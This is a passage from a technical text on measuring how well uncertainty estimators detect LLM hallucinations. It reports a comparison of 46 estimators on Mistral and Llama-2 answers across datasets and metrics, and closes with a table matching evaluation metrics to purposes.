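Agnimo and colleagues compared these metrics on the same data. They tested 46 uncertainty estimators, including most of the training-free detectors described earlier, on answers from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The four datasets were RAGTruth, short factual questions, long answers about Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. Most of the 12 combinations of model and dataset had nearly 2,000 answers.

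Within each combination, they ranked the estimators by each metric and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.98 between AUROC and PRR and 0.86 to 0.99 between AUROC and AUPRC, so the choice of metric made little difference to the overall order. With 46 estimators, though, such correlations mostly reflect the wide gap between good and bad ones, and the order of two estimators with similar scores can still depend on the metric. On Mistral's answers about nonexistent things, for example, the sum of token scores had a higher AUROC than the plain token count (0.68 versus 0.66) but a lower PRR (0.25 versus 0.35).

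The values are much less alike than the rankings. RAGTruth's annotators marked two kinds of hallucination, conflicts with the source and claims without support in it. The researchers could therefore count an answer as wrong if it had either kind or only if it had both. These are the best values any estimator reached on each metric, so they are slightly inflated by selection:

| Model and definition of an error | Error rate | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC / error rate | PRR |
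|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, either kind | 0.668 | 0.761 | 0.842 | 1.26 | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B, both kinds | 0.161 | 0.767 | 0.344 | 2.14 | 0.665 |
| Llama-2-13B, either kind | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.699 | 1.23 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2-13B, both kinds | 0.186 | 0.771 | 0.353 | 1.90 | 0.692 |

For Mistral, AUROC hardly changes between the two definitions, while AUPRC falls by more than half and normalised AUPRC rises by 70%. Llama's detectors rank clearly better under the stricter definition, yet their AUPRC halves. Neither AUPRC nor normalised AUPRC is safe for comparing results from data with different error rates.

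The choice of dataset affected the rankings far more than the choice of metric. For a given model, the average Kendall correlation between the AUROC rankings on different datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13. Kendall's correlation usually gives lower values than the one used to compare the metrics, but that can't account for so large a difference. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, the token count had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best estimator reached 0.69.

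The estimators' rankings also depended on the definition of quality. When Agnimo and colleagues counted each answer as hallucinated or not, the PRR rankings were similar for both kinds of hallucination, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. The correlations were negative for all three models when they instead measured the share of each answer that was hallucinated. An evaluator with limited time will usually learn more from adding a second dataset or checking the labels than from adding a fourth metric.

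### Which metric for which purpose

| Purpose | Metric |
|---|---|
| Compare detectors before anyone knows the use | AUROC |
| Act only on the highest-scoring answers | Partial AUROC, or AUPRC if the test data have the error rate expected in use |
| Catch nearly every error | FPR at 95% recall |
| Send flagged answers to reviewers | Precision at the required recall |
| Withhold doubtful answers | Quality-retention curve and PRR |
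| Rank answers of graded quality | PRR |
| Show users a probability of error | A calibration check, along with AUROC |
| Choose a policy when the costs are roughly known | Net benefit over the plausible range of costs |
| Average over costs that nobody can specify | H-measure, with its cost weights stated |
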